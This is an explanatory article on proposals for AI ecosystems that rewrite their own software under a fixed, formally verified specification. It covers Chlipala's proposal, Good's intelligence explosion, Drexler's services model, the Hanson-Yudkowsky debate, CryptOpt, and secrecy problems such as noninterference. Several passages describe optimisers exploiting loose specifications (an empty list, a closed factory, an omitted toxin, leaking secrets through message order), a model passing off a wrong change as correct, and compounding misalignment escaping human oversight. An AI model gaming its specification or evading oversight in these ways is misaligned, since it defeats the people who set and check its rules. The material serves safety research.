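# AI ecosystems that improve themselves toward a pre-set specification

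## What is an AI ecosystem that improves itself toward a fixed specification?

An AI ecosystem that improves itself toward a fixed specification is a large group of AI agents and programs that work mostly for one another and keep replacing their own software with better versions. A new version goes into service only if it meets a rule that people wrote before the process began. The idea is still a proposal, which the computer scientist Adam Chlipala put in these terms in 2026. He drew on more than sixty years of speculation about machines that design better machines, and on the more practical work of checking software mathematically.

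A hypothetical factory run by AI agents, with no people in it, illustrates the idea. One agent schedules the machines and another orders parts. The scheduler spends half its day on a single kind of order, so it asks a coding agent to write a faster program for those orders. Before the new program can run, it must meet the rules that the factory's human founders set at the start: the goods must match their description, and nothing toxic may leak out. Some years later, the agents design a second factory, which must meet the same rules.

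The walls, the emissions and the freedom to build more factories come from Chlipala's essay *Abstraction Boundaries and Bubbles of Legibility*; the scheduler is only an illustration. People bring requests to the outer edge of the ecosystem and collect the goods there. The software inside may be in languages that no human can read, so the rules have to catch bad programs.

The scenario as a whole is speculative, but parts of it are not far-fetched. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey for economists, Hadfield and Koh (2025) think that within a decade agents may carry out long, complex tasks across the economy with little direct human oversight.

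### The terms, with a sorting program

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system improves the means of making its later versions, so that each gain helps produce further gains. Making a scheduler faster is ordinary improvement. Improving the agent that writes code can be recursive, because that agent may then write better programs, including its own successor. People use the term loosely. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) describes it as AI systems helping to train their successors, which leaves room for plenty of human work. Chlipala's *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers* uses a stronger definition, in which AI systems design their successors.

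A specification is a precise statement of what a system must and must not do. It is "formal" when it is written in mathematical language and a computer can check it. Sorting a list of numbers is about the smallest useful example. *Insertion Sort*, a chapter of the online textbook *Software Foundations*, specifies sorting in two parts. For every possible input list, the output must be in order, meaning no number is larger than the one after it, and the output must be a rearrangement of the input.

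The specification needs both parts. If it had only the first, a program could pass by returning an empty list every time, because an empty list counts as sorted. If it had only the second, a program could pass by returning its input unchanged.

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification in every case the specification covers. In the textbook chapter, a test shows that the program correctly sorts the first eleven digits of pi, while a proof shows that it correctly sorts any list. The proof first establishes that inserting a number into a sorted list keeps the list sorted and loses no numbers. The program starts with an empty list and inserts one number at a time, so its output is correct for a list of any length. A small program called a proof checker then confirms that each step of the proof follows the rules of logic.

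The sorting specification does not cover speed. Insertion sort, the method in the chapter, can need around 500 billion comparisons to sort a million numbers that start in a bad order. Merge sort, another standard method, needs about 20 million. Both meet the specification. Speed here is an objective, the quantity to improve, while the specification is the condition every version must meet.

CryptOpt, a working tool that Chlipala helped to build and describes in *Formal Verification*, also keeps the objective separate from the specification. It makes small random changes to low-level cryptographic code, times the results on real hardware and keeps the fastest version. A separate checker then establishes that this version still computes the same mathematical function as the original. The evaluator is whatever decides whether to accept a change, which may be a test, a person, an AI model acting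 as judge or a proof checker. CryptOpt in effect has two evaluators, a timer for the objective and a proof-based checker for the specification.

The phrase "toward a specification" is slightly misleading because a system can meet its specification from the start and still improve. A sorting program, for example, meets its specification on the first day, and all the later improvement is in speed. A whole ecosystem would need a fuller specification, including some account of what the work is for.

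An earlier version of the textbook chapter, *Insertion Sort*, warns that one can prove that a program satisfies its specification but not that the specification is the right one. More computing power does not remove this limit. As the best available check, *Insertion Sort* defines "sorted" in two ways, one comparing neighbours and the other comparing any two positions, and sets a proof that the definitions agree. Their agreement raises confidence in the specification but does not prove it right. In *Formal Verification*, Chlipala warns that if the specification does not match what people wanted, the proof may leave them worse off than before, because they now feel safe.

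### Chlipala's proposal

Chlipala, an MIT professor who works on programming languages and verification, makes the proposal in an essay on his blog, *Why Software Requirements Get Easier in an AI Economy*. The essay is mostly about cost. Software engineers have long held that their most time-consuming job is finding out what users want. Chlipala expects that job to shrink when most users are programs, since a program's purpose is already in its code or specification, and new programs can take their requirements from there.

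He then names two forms such an economy could take. In one, an ecosystem of automated work improves itself "toward a specification set in advance". In the other, many agents compete and cooperate, and each evolves toward its own specification.

The factory and its offspring belong to the first form, with one owner and one set of rules at the top. Chlipala suggests that the second form could be something like a special economic zone that admits only AI. Agents with different owners trade there under common ground rules, and they may take useful code from one another. *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix*, another of his essays, compares this sharing of code to the way living bacteria pass genes to one another. Each agent in the zone has a specification, but the zone itself may have none beyond the ground rules.

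The difference hardly matters for the cost argument, because the basic goals are machine-readable either way and the agents can derive the requirements for new programs from them. It matters a great deal for safety, where Chlipala relies on the first form. He writes that the challenge becomes specifying the whole AI ecosystem in a way that forces its inhabitants to evolve compatibly with human goals and values. This specification, he concedes, remains at least as hard to write as specifications usually are, but everything that follows from it gets easier.

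Chlipala also thinks the choice is urgent. Deep learning, the method behind today's most popular AI, produces models with little visible structure, and their goals are hard to work out. He believes there may be only a short time to choose between a world of inscrutable learned systems and one of systems with proofs that they meet explicit requirements. Many AI developers would dispute that the second option is available for the most capable systems, but the proposal depends on it.

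### From Good's machine to Drexler's services

The self-improvement half of the idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) argued that people could set a good enough machine to work on designing an even better one, and that an "explosion" would follow in which machines took over all the problems of science and technology. He thought this could lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. He wrote that the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings.

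*The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) gives a sort of recipe for a machine that can design its successor. The builders would start with a machine that has the latent intelligence of a small lizard, spend a good deal more to reach that of a baby, and a little more to reach that of the baby Newton. They would then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978.

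The best-known version is in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine could design better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good worried whether the machine would be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. A pre-set specification is one attempt to express that worry, and the earlier remark about serving human beings, in a form a computer can check.

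Most later writers pictured the intelligence explosion inside a single agent that rewrites itself. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, K. Eric Drexler (2019) instead described it as happening across a distributed system. He argued that if AI advances can gradually automate all human tasks, they can also automate AI research, since that consists of human tasks. AI research involves many loosely connected jobs, such as inventing training methods, building benchmarks and designing chips, and none of them requires a system that can do everything. Specialised tools can therefore keep improving one another without any single tool modifying itself.

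Drexler calls the result Comprehensive AI Services, a growing collection of services, one of which is developing new services. He writes that this model has "no locus of activity that corresponds to recursive 'self' improvement".

His later essay *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* gives an example. Researchers once worked out by hand the formulas for adjusting each family of neural networks during training. Once software took over this work, many more people could build neural networks, and some of what they built now speeds up AI research.

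Good partly anticipated this. He expected the machines to communicate with one another and remarked in 1962 that, if they communicated closely enough, whether they were one machine or several would be a matter of definition. Drexler thinks the distinction is much more than a matter of definition, because people can test separate, stable components individually, set them against one another and control what information each receives. None of this is easy with one opaque agent. He also holds that systems designed to provide services are docile by default, in so far as the word applies to them. He does not claim that this solves the problem of control, and he accepts that there is no sharp line between safe services and unsafe agents.

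Chlipala's ecosystem is much like Drexler's in that both consist of many programs that produce further programs, with people outside the inner loop. They differ in what keeps the process on course. Drexler relies on people and on models of people. Human work shifts from building systems to describing tasks and judging results, while AI services interpret requests, ask for clarification, monitor deployed systems and learn from feedback.

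Drexler writes that explicit rules and direct instruction "seem inadequate" for tasks that require a broad understanding of human preferences. He suggests adding a model, trained on news, history, law, philosophy and science fiction, that predicts what people would approve or disapprove of. He also says that a system can be kept focused on its task without a formal specification of that task.

Drexler's evaluator is a person assisted by a learned model, and Chlipala's is a proof checker with a fixed written specification. The learned model can handle matters that nobody managed to write down, but it can be wrong, and Drexler notes that a prediction of approval may miss consequences that nobody foresaw. A proof holds in every case its specification covers, but it doesn't correct errors or omissions in that specification.

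### Why a small error could become a catastrophe

Ordinary software is full of mistakes, but people mostly find and fix them. Recursive self-improvement could disrupt this process. In *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers*, Chlipala describes a danger that starts with a "small" misalignment between the first AI systems and the people who made them. As the systems design more capable successors, the effects of the misalignment grow, perhaps too fast for people to notice and react usefully.

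An error can enter in two ways. The first is drift, in which a new version departs slightly from what its predecessor was supposed to do and later versions build on the departure. A fixed specification with a proof at every step directly addresses drift. The second is a mistake in the original specification. Suppose the factory's founders list the toxic substances that may not pass through the walls and leave one out. Every new process and every new factory can then meet the rules while releasing that substance. If releasing it is cheap, a search for cheaper processes will tend to find ones that do. The proofs do not help with this kind of error, because they guarantee that every later factory follows the same incomplete list.

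Drexler is less worried about speed. He says that people slow research down by taking part in it, but can guide and monitor it from outside the loop without causing delay. Monitoring from outside only helps if someone can recognise trouble and step in before it spreads, and Chlipala doubts that people can. He would have them make their judgements before anything starts to accelerate. They would then have to judge correctly, or at least well enough, while they still know little about what the system will become.

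Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on three questions. The first is how the loop works, and in particular whether it can keep producing better programs when its goal never changes. The second is how the specification limits the loop, since the search can use anything the text leaves open. The third and hardest is what would make the system safe, because a proof covers only what someone thought to write down.

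## How would a fixed goal produce better programs?

A fixed goal specifies what a program must achieve but not how. There are usually a great many ways to do it, most of which nobody has tried, and the improvement loop searches among them.

In each round, an agent detects that part of its work uses more resources than it should. It derives the requirements for a new program from its own specification or code, searches for candidates and checks them against those requirements. It then puts the best one into service, and the next round starts with that program in place. The factory's scheduler has just completed the first step by detecting that it spends too much time, half its day, on one kind of order.

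### Where the requirements come from

Suppose the scheduler's specification has two rules: every order goes to a machine that can make it, and no machine has two jobs at once. A program for one kind of order needs the same two rules, limited to orders of that kind, so the scheduler can copy them. Programs can seldom copy requirements from human users because, as Chlipala notes in *Why Software Requirements Get Easier in an AI Economy*, people tend not to publish their goals in machine-readable form. Teams that build new web browsers already do something similar to the scheduler when they start from Internet standards, which specify how a page's code should appear on the screen.

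An agent without a written specification can instead require a new program to give the same answers as the old one, but this also copies the old program's mistakes. If the old program is a scheduler that double-books a machine every 29 February, its replacement will do the same. A written rule against double-booking would expose the fault, because nobody could prove that such a program obeys the rule.

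Large specifications have faults too. A commenter on Chlipala's essay had worked on corporate projects with thousands of requirements that never became fully consistent. If two requirements contradict each other, no program can satisfy both, so the search finds nothing. Chlipala's argument therefore depends on starting with a good specification.

### Raising a number to the thirteenth power

Chlipala gives a small example of the loop. A general function raises a number x to the power n by three rules. If n is 0, the answer is 1. If n is even, the function calls itself to get x to the power n/2 and multiplies the result by itself. If n is odd, it calls itself to get x to the power n − 1 and multiplies the result by x.

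An agent uses this function often and notices that half of its calls have 13 as the exponent. It can then apply partial evaluation, which means running in advance every part of a program that depends only on known inputs. In this case, the agent knows the exponent but not x.

| Exponent | What the general function does | What remains once the exponent is known |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Odd: calls itself with 12, multiplies by x | x13 = x · x12 |
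| 12 | Even: calls itself with 6, squares the result | x12 = x6 · x6 |
| 6 | Even: calls itself with 3, squares the result | x6 = x3 · x3 |
| 3 | Odd: calls itself with 2, multiplies by x | x3 = x · x2 |
| 2 | Even: calls itself with 1, squares the result | x2 = x · x |
| 1 | Odd: calls itself with 0, multiplies by x | Nothing, because x · 1 is x |
| 0 | Returns 1 | Nothing |

The general function makes seven calls and does six multiplications, and it checks seven times whether the exponent is zero and six times whether it is even. The specialised version, which Chlipala names power13, runs the right-hand column from bottom to top. It does five multiplications and makes no further calls or checks.

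The requirement for power13 is just as easy to derive. The general function must return x to the power n for every number x and every whole number n from zero up. Setting n to 13 means that power13 must return x to the power 13 for every x.

Since power13 can't compute any other power, the agent keeps the general function as well, which takes more storage. Producing power13 also takes time. If that takes a second and each use saves a millionth of a second, the agent recovers the time after a million uses. Half the calls have other exponents and get no faster, so if all calls originally took about the same time, even a power13 that took no time would only halve the total. Web browsers make the same tradeoff when they translate the parts of a page's code that run most often into faster machine code while the page is running.

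Chlipala expects that in much of future software development, an agent will begin with a broad mission and little idea of how to carry it out, and will collect notes on what works. Some of its code will turn out to be irrelevant or to handle cases that rarely come up, and a specialised program can leave that code out. He suggests that all sorts of software projects could count as specialisations of one complex initial program.

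Partial evaluation can produce power13 mechanically because the general function already contains the method. A factory agent looking for a cheaper coating for steel can derive from its specification what the coating must do, but the specification doesn't contain a recipe, so the agent has to search for one.

### Searching for faster cryptography

CryptOpt does this kind of search for cryptographic code. Secure web connections depend on arithmetic with whole numbers far too long for a processor to handle in one piece. Ordinary compilers, which translate programs into processor instructions, do poorly on this arithmetic because many of their best techniques are for loops and branches, and the code is almost entirely long runs of additions and multiplications. Experts have therefore written many of the fastest versions by hand.

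CryptOpt starts from the output of Fiat Cryptography, a verified compiler that Chlipala helped build. Fiat Cryptography takes general arithmetic routines that people have proved correct and specialises them for one large prime, much as partial evaluation specialises the power function for 13. All the major web browsers use some of the code it generates. But its proof used to cover only the steps down to a simple intermediate language, and an ordinary compiler turned that into machine code. The result was slower than the experts' code, and a bug in the ordinary compiler could still make it wrong.

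In *CryptOpt* (2023), Kuepper, Erbsen and colleagues replaced the ordinary compiler with a random search. The search begins with an arbitrary correct translation and changes one thing at a time. It may move an operation to another point where all its inputs are ready, or swap an instruction for another that does the same job. It keeps the change if the new version is no slower than the old one, and otherwise undoes it.

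A search like this can get stuck with a bad starting point, so CryptOpt tries 20 different starting points. Each gets 1,000 changes. The most promising then gets another 180,000, for a total of 200,000 changes in a run.

The fitness measure, which decides which version survives, is the median time over many runs of the two versions in random order. Because the timings come from the real processor, the search requires no theory of how the processor works and can be run again when a manufacturer releases a new chip. Reliable timings were surprisingly hard to get. For some chips, the search did better on a different machine, apparently because the timings there were steadier.

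At the end of the search, an equivalence checker compares the winning program with the original intermediate program. It runs both programs on symbols instead of numbers, which gives a formula for each output. It then simplifies the formulas using rules such as "the order of an addition does not matter". If the two programs' formulas simplify to the same ones, the programs give the same results for every possible input. The researchers proved the checker correct with Coq, a system for writing and checking proofs.

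Kuepper and colleagues tested CryptOpt on multiplication and squaring for nine primes, using ten models of Intel and AMD processor. On average, its code ran 1.74 times as fast as code from GCC and 1.40 times as fast as code from Clang, two standard compilers. Multiplication for the curve that Bitcoin uses ran 2.62 times as fast as GCC's version, but for two of the largest primes CryptOpt's code was 2 or 3 percent slower than GCC's. The programs for these primes are long, and the researchers suspect that a single small change makes too little difference for the timer to detect.

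CryptOpt had more trouble beating code written by human experts. The researchers put its arithmetic into OpenSSL, a widely used security library, and timed a complete cryptographic operation. With CryptOpt's arithmetic, one hand-written version improved from 530,000 processor cycles to 524,000, but another slowed from 455,000 to 461,000. CryptOpt was faster on the three newest Intel chips, for which nobody had yet tuned the code by hand, though the researchers expected experts to retake the lead there in time. CryptOpt mainly saves expert labour, since one machine generated and verified all 18 routines in 20 to 40 hours.

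### Why nobody has to trust the search

The equivalence checker compares two programs regardless of where they came from. If a bug in the search produced a wrong program, the checker would reject it before it reached anyone's browser. People therefore don't have to trust the search, only the mathematical definition of the routine, the formal description of what each processor instruction does, Coq, and the processor itself.

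The same reasoning would apply if a language model suggested the changes. A model might suggest removing a whole block of unnecessary code, a change that a search moving one instruction at a time would rarely find. It might also present a wrong change as correct, and the checker would catch the error. Researchers have begun to use AI in verified cryptography, as in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026).

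In *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers*, Chlipala describes verification as a better way to evaluate candidates in an evolutionary process. He points out that natural selection evaluates an animal through the one life it happens to lead, which takes a long time. A proof shows that a program meets its specification in every case before the program runs.

A proof gives only a yes or a no, so a search can't use it to judge which of two wrong programs is closer to being right. CryptOpt makes only changes that should preserve the program's behaviour, so its search stays among correct programs and can compare them by measured speed. An older tool, STOKE, combines correctness and speed in a single score, and its search can pass through incorrect programs. When Kuepper and colleagues used it to write one of these routines from scratch, it had found no correct program after more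 than three days, largely because STOKE is meant for much shorter routines.

Putting a language model into CryptOpt would also take more than replacing the search, because the researchers designed the checker alongside it to follow exactly the kinds of change the search makes. A model could produce a correct program by an unfamiliar trick, and the checker might reject it. This would be safe, but it would waste some of the inventiveness the model was meant to add.

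CryptOpt times candidates during its search and verifies only the final winner. That is reasonable when the candidates come from a simple search that reorders instructions, but code from an untrusted model could do damage while being timed, before any proof exists. Checking every candidate first would be practical for some routines. At 0.29 seconds a check, 200,000 candidates for one common curve would take about 16 hours. The same number for the slowest routine in the study, at 315 seconds a check, would take two years. Timing the candidates on an isolated machine instead would take less computation.

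Finally, the proof covers only the results and the contents of memory. Cryptographic code must also avoid revealing secrets through how long it takes to run. The researchers' argument that CryptOpt's code meets this requirement relies partly on the kinds of change the search makes, so someone would have to make that argument again if a language model made the changes. The checker would help, because it rejects any program with a branch and allows only fixed positions in memory, which rules out two common ways for secrets to leak.

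### When the loop feeds itself

CryptOpt improves programs but doesn't get better at improving them. The programs it produces multiply large numbers, and faster multiplication doesn't improve its next search. Fiat Cryptography isn't recursive either, because it can't compile itself. It can compile only a small part of the language its developers wrote it in, and that part is too limited for writing a compiler.

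A compiler that can compile itself may still gain little from doing so. In *Recursion, Magic*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) considered an optimising compiler, which makes programs faster without changing what they do. Running it on its own code produces a faster compiler. The faster compiler applies the same optimisations, so running it on the compiler's code again produces the same output sooner, and the improvement stops after one round.

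He allowed for an exception, a compiler with so many possible optimisations to try that it always runs out of time. A faster version would try more of them and so find a little more speed. If the first round makes the compiler 20 percent faster and each later gain is a fifth of the one before, the total gain goes from 20 percent to 24, then 24.8, and never passes 25. This loop is recursive, but only weakly, because each gain leads to a much smaller one. If every gain led to another at least as large, the total would grow without limit.

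Chlipala challenges researchers to build a verified compiler that compiles itself while searching a very large space of programs on many processors at once. In such a system, speed feeds back into quality because a faster compiler can examine more candidate programs.

CryptOpt gives some idea of how much that might help. Its progress was roughly logarithmic in the number of changes tried, so each doubling of that number added about the same gain. A search that ran 10 percent faster would get only about a seventh of that gain in the same time. Gains this small would make the loop weak. A search that learned which changes to try could do better, and a language model might make a real difference there.

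### What a fixed function can and cannot gain

There is also a limit to how little computation a program for a fixed function can use. The specialised power function already uses as few multiplications as possible. It makes five, and no method that only multiplies can compute x¹³ in four. Three multiplications can reach x⁸ only through x² and x⁴, and no two of x, x², x⁴ and x⁸ multiply to x¹³. Any other three multiplications reach x⁶ at most, so a fourth reaches x¹² at most. The agent can't reduce the number of multiplications, but it could still look for a faster way to do each one.

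An open-ended mission has no such floor. The factory's mission might be to supply useful goods within its rules, and when one process uses as few resources as it can, the agents can invent another process or a different product. As a simple model of the difference, suppose a fixed function uses 100 units of resources to run, of which 40 are unavoidable, and each round of improvement removes a fifth of the avoidable part. Suppose each round on the open-ended mission raises the value of what the factory makes from the same resources by a fifth.

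| Rounds | Cost of the fixed function | Runs for the same money, compared with the start | Output of the open-ended mission, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 88 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 59.7 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 46.4 | 2.2 | 6.2 |
| 20 | 40.7 | 2.5 | 38.3 |

The fixed function and the factory differ little after one round. After twenty, the fixed function has nearly reached its limit of 2.5 times as many runs for the same money, while the factory's output has grown 38-fold.

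The last column generously assumes that another 20 percent gain is always available. If the gains halve each time, from 20 percent to 10 and then 5, the factory's output levels off about 46 percent above where it started. Without a floor, output can keep growing, but only if something keeps producing ideas.

A specification that never changes can allow improvement to continue for a long time if it describes a mission or a set of limits, but improvement toward one exact function will eventually run out.

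### Hanson's UberTool

The economist Robin Hanson doubted that ideas would keep coming fast enough. He made this case in a 2008 online debate with Yudkowsky, later published as the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Tools often help to improve other tools, and sometimes they improve each other in a circle, as when a better lathe cuts better gears for the next lathe. If the circle is short and the help is strong, all the tools in it may improve quickly, which Hanson calls a storm of mutual improvement. He argues that such storms usually end soon and that no more than three in human history have been big enough to change the world economy's growth rate substantially.

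Hanson then imagines a company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are very good at improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until it can suddenly dominate most industries. He asks what it would take to convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

Hanson's test case is the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that his team use computers to build tools that would help it build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. Engelbart had understood the most powerful invention of the century very early, and he had a skilled team working to this plan. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Its tools had not made it radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson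 argues that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually build up across a large community of toolmakers and users.

Yudkowsky replied in *Recursion, Magic* that the mouse was not recursive enough. A computer might have made Engelbart's people 10 percent better at some tasks, but the mouse did not design better mice, and people still did most of the work. Yudkowsky wrote that things might have gone differently if every click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

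Hanson was not persuaded. He thought 10 percent was far too low an estimate of how much computers help office workers. He also asked why only changes to the mind should count as recursive, when many innovations have widened the range of things people can improve, yet the growth rate has rarely changed.

EURISKO, a program Douglas Lenat built around 1980, is an awkward case for Yudkowsky, as he recognised. It worked by rules of thumb and could rewrite them, including the rules for rewriting rules. It became champion of the war game Traveller without having played a human before. It was about as recursive as a program can be, yet it stopped improving, even though Lenat helped by pruning its rules. Yudkowsky thinks this was because it lacked insight and made its changes either blindly or by simple procedures. He may well be right, but that also means that knowing a system can rewrite itself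 doesn't help us much to predict how far it will improve.

Hanson's argument is stronger against a secretive company than against an ecosystem. A large population of agents that make tools for one another is already the kind of community that he thinks produces small insights, and each time an agent notices a need, it adds to the stock of insights. The agents can also work on their own replacements, which the mouse could not do, and this has begun in a limited way. Willison notes a 2026 report from OpenAI that coding agents are reshaping its researchers' daily work. Anthropic said in the same year that systems capable of recursive self-improvement did not yet exist but could arrive "before most institutions are prepared", according to Der Spiegel (2026).

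Chlipala wants to keep the ecosystem largely apart from people because that keeps its specifications simple. This could work against him, because the more isolated the ecosystem is, the more of those thousands of small insights the agents will have to find for themselves.

### How fast the gains could compound

According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky argued in a December 2008 post that a process good at improving other processes should either stall or take off once turned on itself. He thought steady progress at a human pace would be very unlikely.

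*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) models a system's capability, I, as growing at a rate of a × Iᵖ, where a is a constant and p describes how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth. In this model, capability becomes infinite within a finite time if p is greater than 1. This can't happen if p is 1 or less, even if a varies, as long as a stays bounded.

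Suppose capability starts at 1 and a is 0.1 per year. If p is 2, capability reaches infinity after ten years. If p is 1, it grows exponentially, reaching 2.7 after ten years and 148 after fifty. If p is one half, it reaches 2.3 after ten years and about 12 after fifty. For any p between 0 and 1, capability keeps rising without limit, but by a smaller percentage each year.

No real system reaches infinity, so a result like the one for p = 2 means that some limit outside the formula must restrain growth. Jafari and colleagues look for that limit in electricity, cooling, memory and the speed at which data can move. Erasing one bit also takes a minimum amount of energy, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature, though engineering limits are likely to matter much sooner. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) also analyses how the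 limits of computation restrict recursive self-improvement.

Jafari and colleagues propose estimating the exponent p from records of power use, data and benchmark scores, by comparing how fast capability is growing with how high it already is. The estimate depends on how one measures capability, a limitation they acknowledge. Still, an ecosystem's operators could keep such records from the first day and cap its electricity use if p stayed above 1.

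## What would the specification forbid, and what would it leave open?

A specification divides everything a program could do into acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, define this mathematically. A run of a program is a sequence of states, and a run that stops is treated as repeating its last state forever. A specification is the set of acceptable runs, and a program meets it if every run the program can produce is in the set.

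Computer scientists say that a program refines a specification when it does nothing the specification rules out. Among programs that meet this condition, an objective such as speed determines which are better. A new version may behave in ways that no earlier version did, as long as the specification allows them.

### Too loose and too tight

Suppose the factory has an email server. An employee with three messages asks the server to list them, and the founders have to decide which answers are acceptable.

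| Rule for the list | Acceptable lists | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| It contains only the employee's own messages, none of them twice | 16 | Admits a server that hides messages or returns none |
| It contains each of the employee's messages exactly once | 6 | Admits any order |
| It contains each message exactly once, oldest first | 1 | Excludes a faster server that reads messages in the order they lie on the disk |

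The loosest rule, like the incomplete sorting rule, accepts an empty list. That is the quickest list to produce, so a search for faster programs will tend to find one that returns it, and an employee could then miss a warning about a leak. The tightest rule does no harm, but it rejects a useful program to enforce an order that the employee may not care about.

In *Automatic Programming Should Be More Like SQL*, Chlipala defends the freedom that the middle rule leaves. SQL is a language for querying databases, and unless a query specifies an order, the database can return its results in whatever order is convenient. If every query fixed the order, a clever new way of storing the data might be useless. To test whether a specification is tight enough, Chlipala proposes that a company imagine its biggest competitor writing any program it likes that meets the specification. The middle rule seems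 to pass, since the worst a competitor could apparently do is shuffle the messages.

### Why a closed factory breaks no rules

Some useful specifications forbid very little. Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* gives the example of Rust, a programming language whose compiler guarantees that programs written in its safe part will not make memory errors. The guarantee leaves almost everything else open, including whether a program does anything at all.

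The absence of memory errors is a safety property, which requires that something bad never happens. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. The Surfing Complexity blog post *A liveness example in TLA+* (2024) illustrates the difference with traffic lights. Two crossing roads must never both have a green light, which is a safety property. Each light must eventually turn green, which is a liveness property. If every light stayed red forever, the junction would meet the first requirement but not the second, because no one would ever get across.

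Alpern and Schneider treat a property as a set of runs and define the two kinds exactly. P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P, so a violation happens at an identifiable point and can't be undone. P is a liveness property if every finite beginning has at least one continuation in P, so it is never too late for the good thing to happen. They prove that every property combines a safety property and a liveness property. For a sorting program, the safety part is that the output is correct if the program stops, and the liveness part is that it stops. A program that runs forever without producing anything satisfies the safety part.

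The factory's two original rules, on accurate descriptions and toxic leaks, are safety properties, and a factory that never opens satisfies both. If the objective is to cut costs, closing the factory may even be the best solution.

The founders could add the liveness property that the factory eventually fills every order. But "eventually" would let the agents put off an order for a century without breaking the rule. A thirty-day deadline works better. It is technically a safety property, because missing it is a bad thing that happens at a definite moment. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) also classifies a limit on the longest response time as a safety property. A closed factory would miss the deadline, so doing nothing satisfies only the safety properties that forbid actions.

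If a customer orders something that the factory can't make without a toxic leak, no program can meet the deadline without breaking another rule. The founders might let the factory refuse an order, as long as it replies within thirty days. But a factory that refuses every order would then satisfy the specification, so the founders would also have to specify which refusals are acceptable.

### How a correct email server gives away a secret

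In *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers*, Chlipala describes a flaw in the middle rule for the email server. He compares two situations that differ only in the contents of the boss's inbox. In both, the server may list the employee's own messages in any order, and the rule doesn't prevent it from looking in the boss's inbox to choose that order.

For example, the server might list messages alphabetically by sender if the boss has received an email about layoffs, and in reverse if not. Anyone who knows the trick can tell from the order whether the boss received one. The list always contains the right messages, so a proof checker would accept the program. Three messages have six possible orders, enough to encode the answers to two yes-or-no questions per request. Ten messages have 3,628,800 orders, enough for 21 questions.

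A search could also produce an unintended leak. Suppose a new version stores everybody's mail in one file and puts each incoming message into the first free gap. When the boss deletes an email, the employee's next message may be stored there. Listing messages in disk order is fast, but the order of the employee's messages would then depend partly on what the boss has deleted.

Compilers have the same weakness. Chlipala imagines a compiler that serves many customers whose source code is confidential. Each program has many correct translations, and the compiler's choice among them could reveal something about another customer's code. The compiler needs this freedom to make new optimisations possible.

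### What secrecy requires

The rule that the founders left out is noninterference, which requires that secrets make no difference to what an outsider observes. Let L be everything the employee is entitled to know, let H be the secrets, and let out(L, H) be what the employee sees. A deterministic server, one that always gives the same answer in the same situation, satisfies noninterference if

out(L, H₁) = out(L, H₂)

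for every L and every pair of secrets H₁ and H₂. In the example, changing the boss's inbox must not change the employee's list.

No single run can show a violation. If the list arrives in reverse order, that may be the order the server always uses, and the only way to tell is to compare it with a run in which the boss's inbox is different. Noninterference is therefore a set of acceptable systems, where each system is a set of runs, rather than a set of acceptable runs. Clarkson and Schneider call this a hyperproperty. It can still be proved. One method treats two copies of a program as a single larger program, gives them the same public inputs and different secrets, and proves that their public outputs always match.

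When a specification leaves a choice open, out(L, H) is a set of possible answers, so the definition needs to change. An obvious version requires this set to be the same whatever the secrets are. The middle rule satisfies this requirement, since all six orders are possible regardless of the boss's mail, but a program that meets the rule may not satisfy it.

Clarkson and Schneider give an example in which refining a system makes it leak a secret. The original system may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Both outputs are possible whatever the secret is, so an observer learns nothing for certain. A program that always outputs the secret bit refines this system, because it does only what the system could already do. But it reveals the secret every time, because the refinement removed the other possible outputs that had hidden it.

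Specialists call this the refinement paradox, and *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) credits a 1989 paper by Jacob with showing that refinement can lose secrecy. *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (2009) suggests that "paradox" may be too strong. Refinement preserves what a specification describes, and there is no reason to expect it to preserve properties of the specification itself. A self-improving ecosystem still risks losing secrecy this way, because it refines its specification repeatedly, and a faster program often comes from settling a choice the specification left open.

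*Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives a more realistic case, in which one program may send messages to another but not receive any from it. If the sending routine reports an error when the receiver's queue is full, the receiver can signal to the sender by letting its queue fill up or emptying it. A standard refinement proof can miss this if it compares the messages in the queues but not the error report. Sun and colleagues also found two hidden channels in a published standard for aircraft operating systems on multicore processors, and proved a corrected design secure. Earlier work had already reported both channels in the single-core version.

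### Time and other side channels

A server that always lists messages in the same order can still leak information through its response time. If it searches a file containing everybody's mail, it may answer more slowly when the boss has more mail. The founders can forbid this by counting the response time as part of out(L, H), so that the equation covers both the list and the delay.

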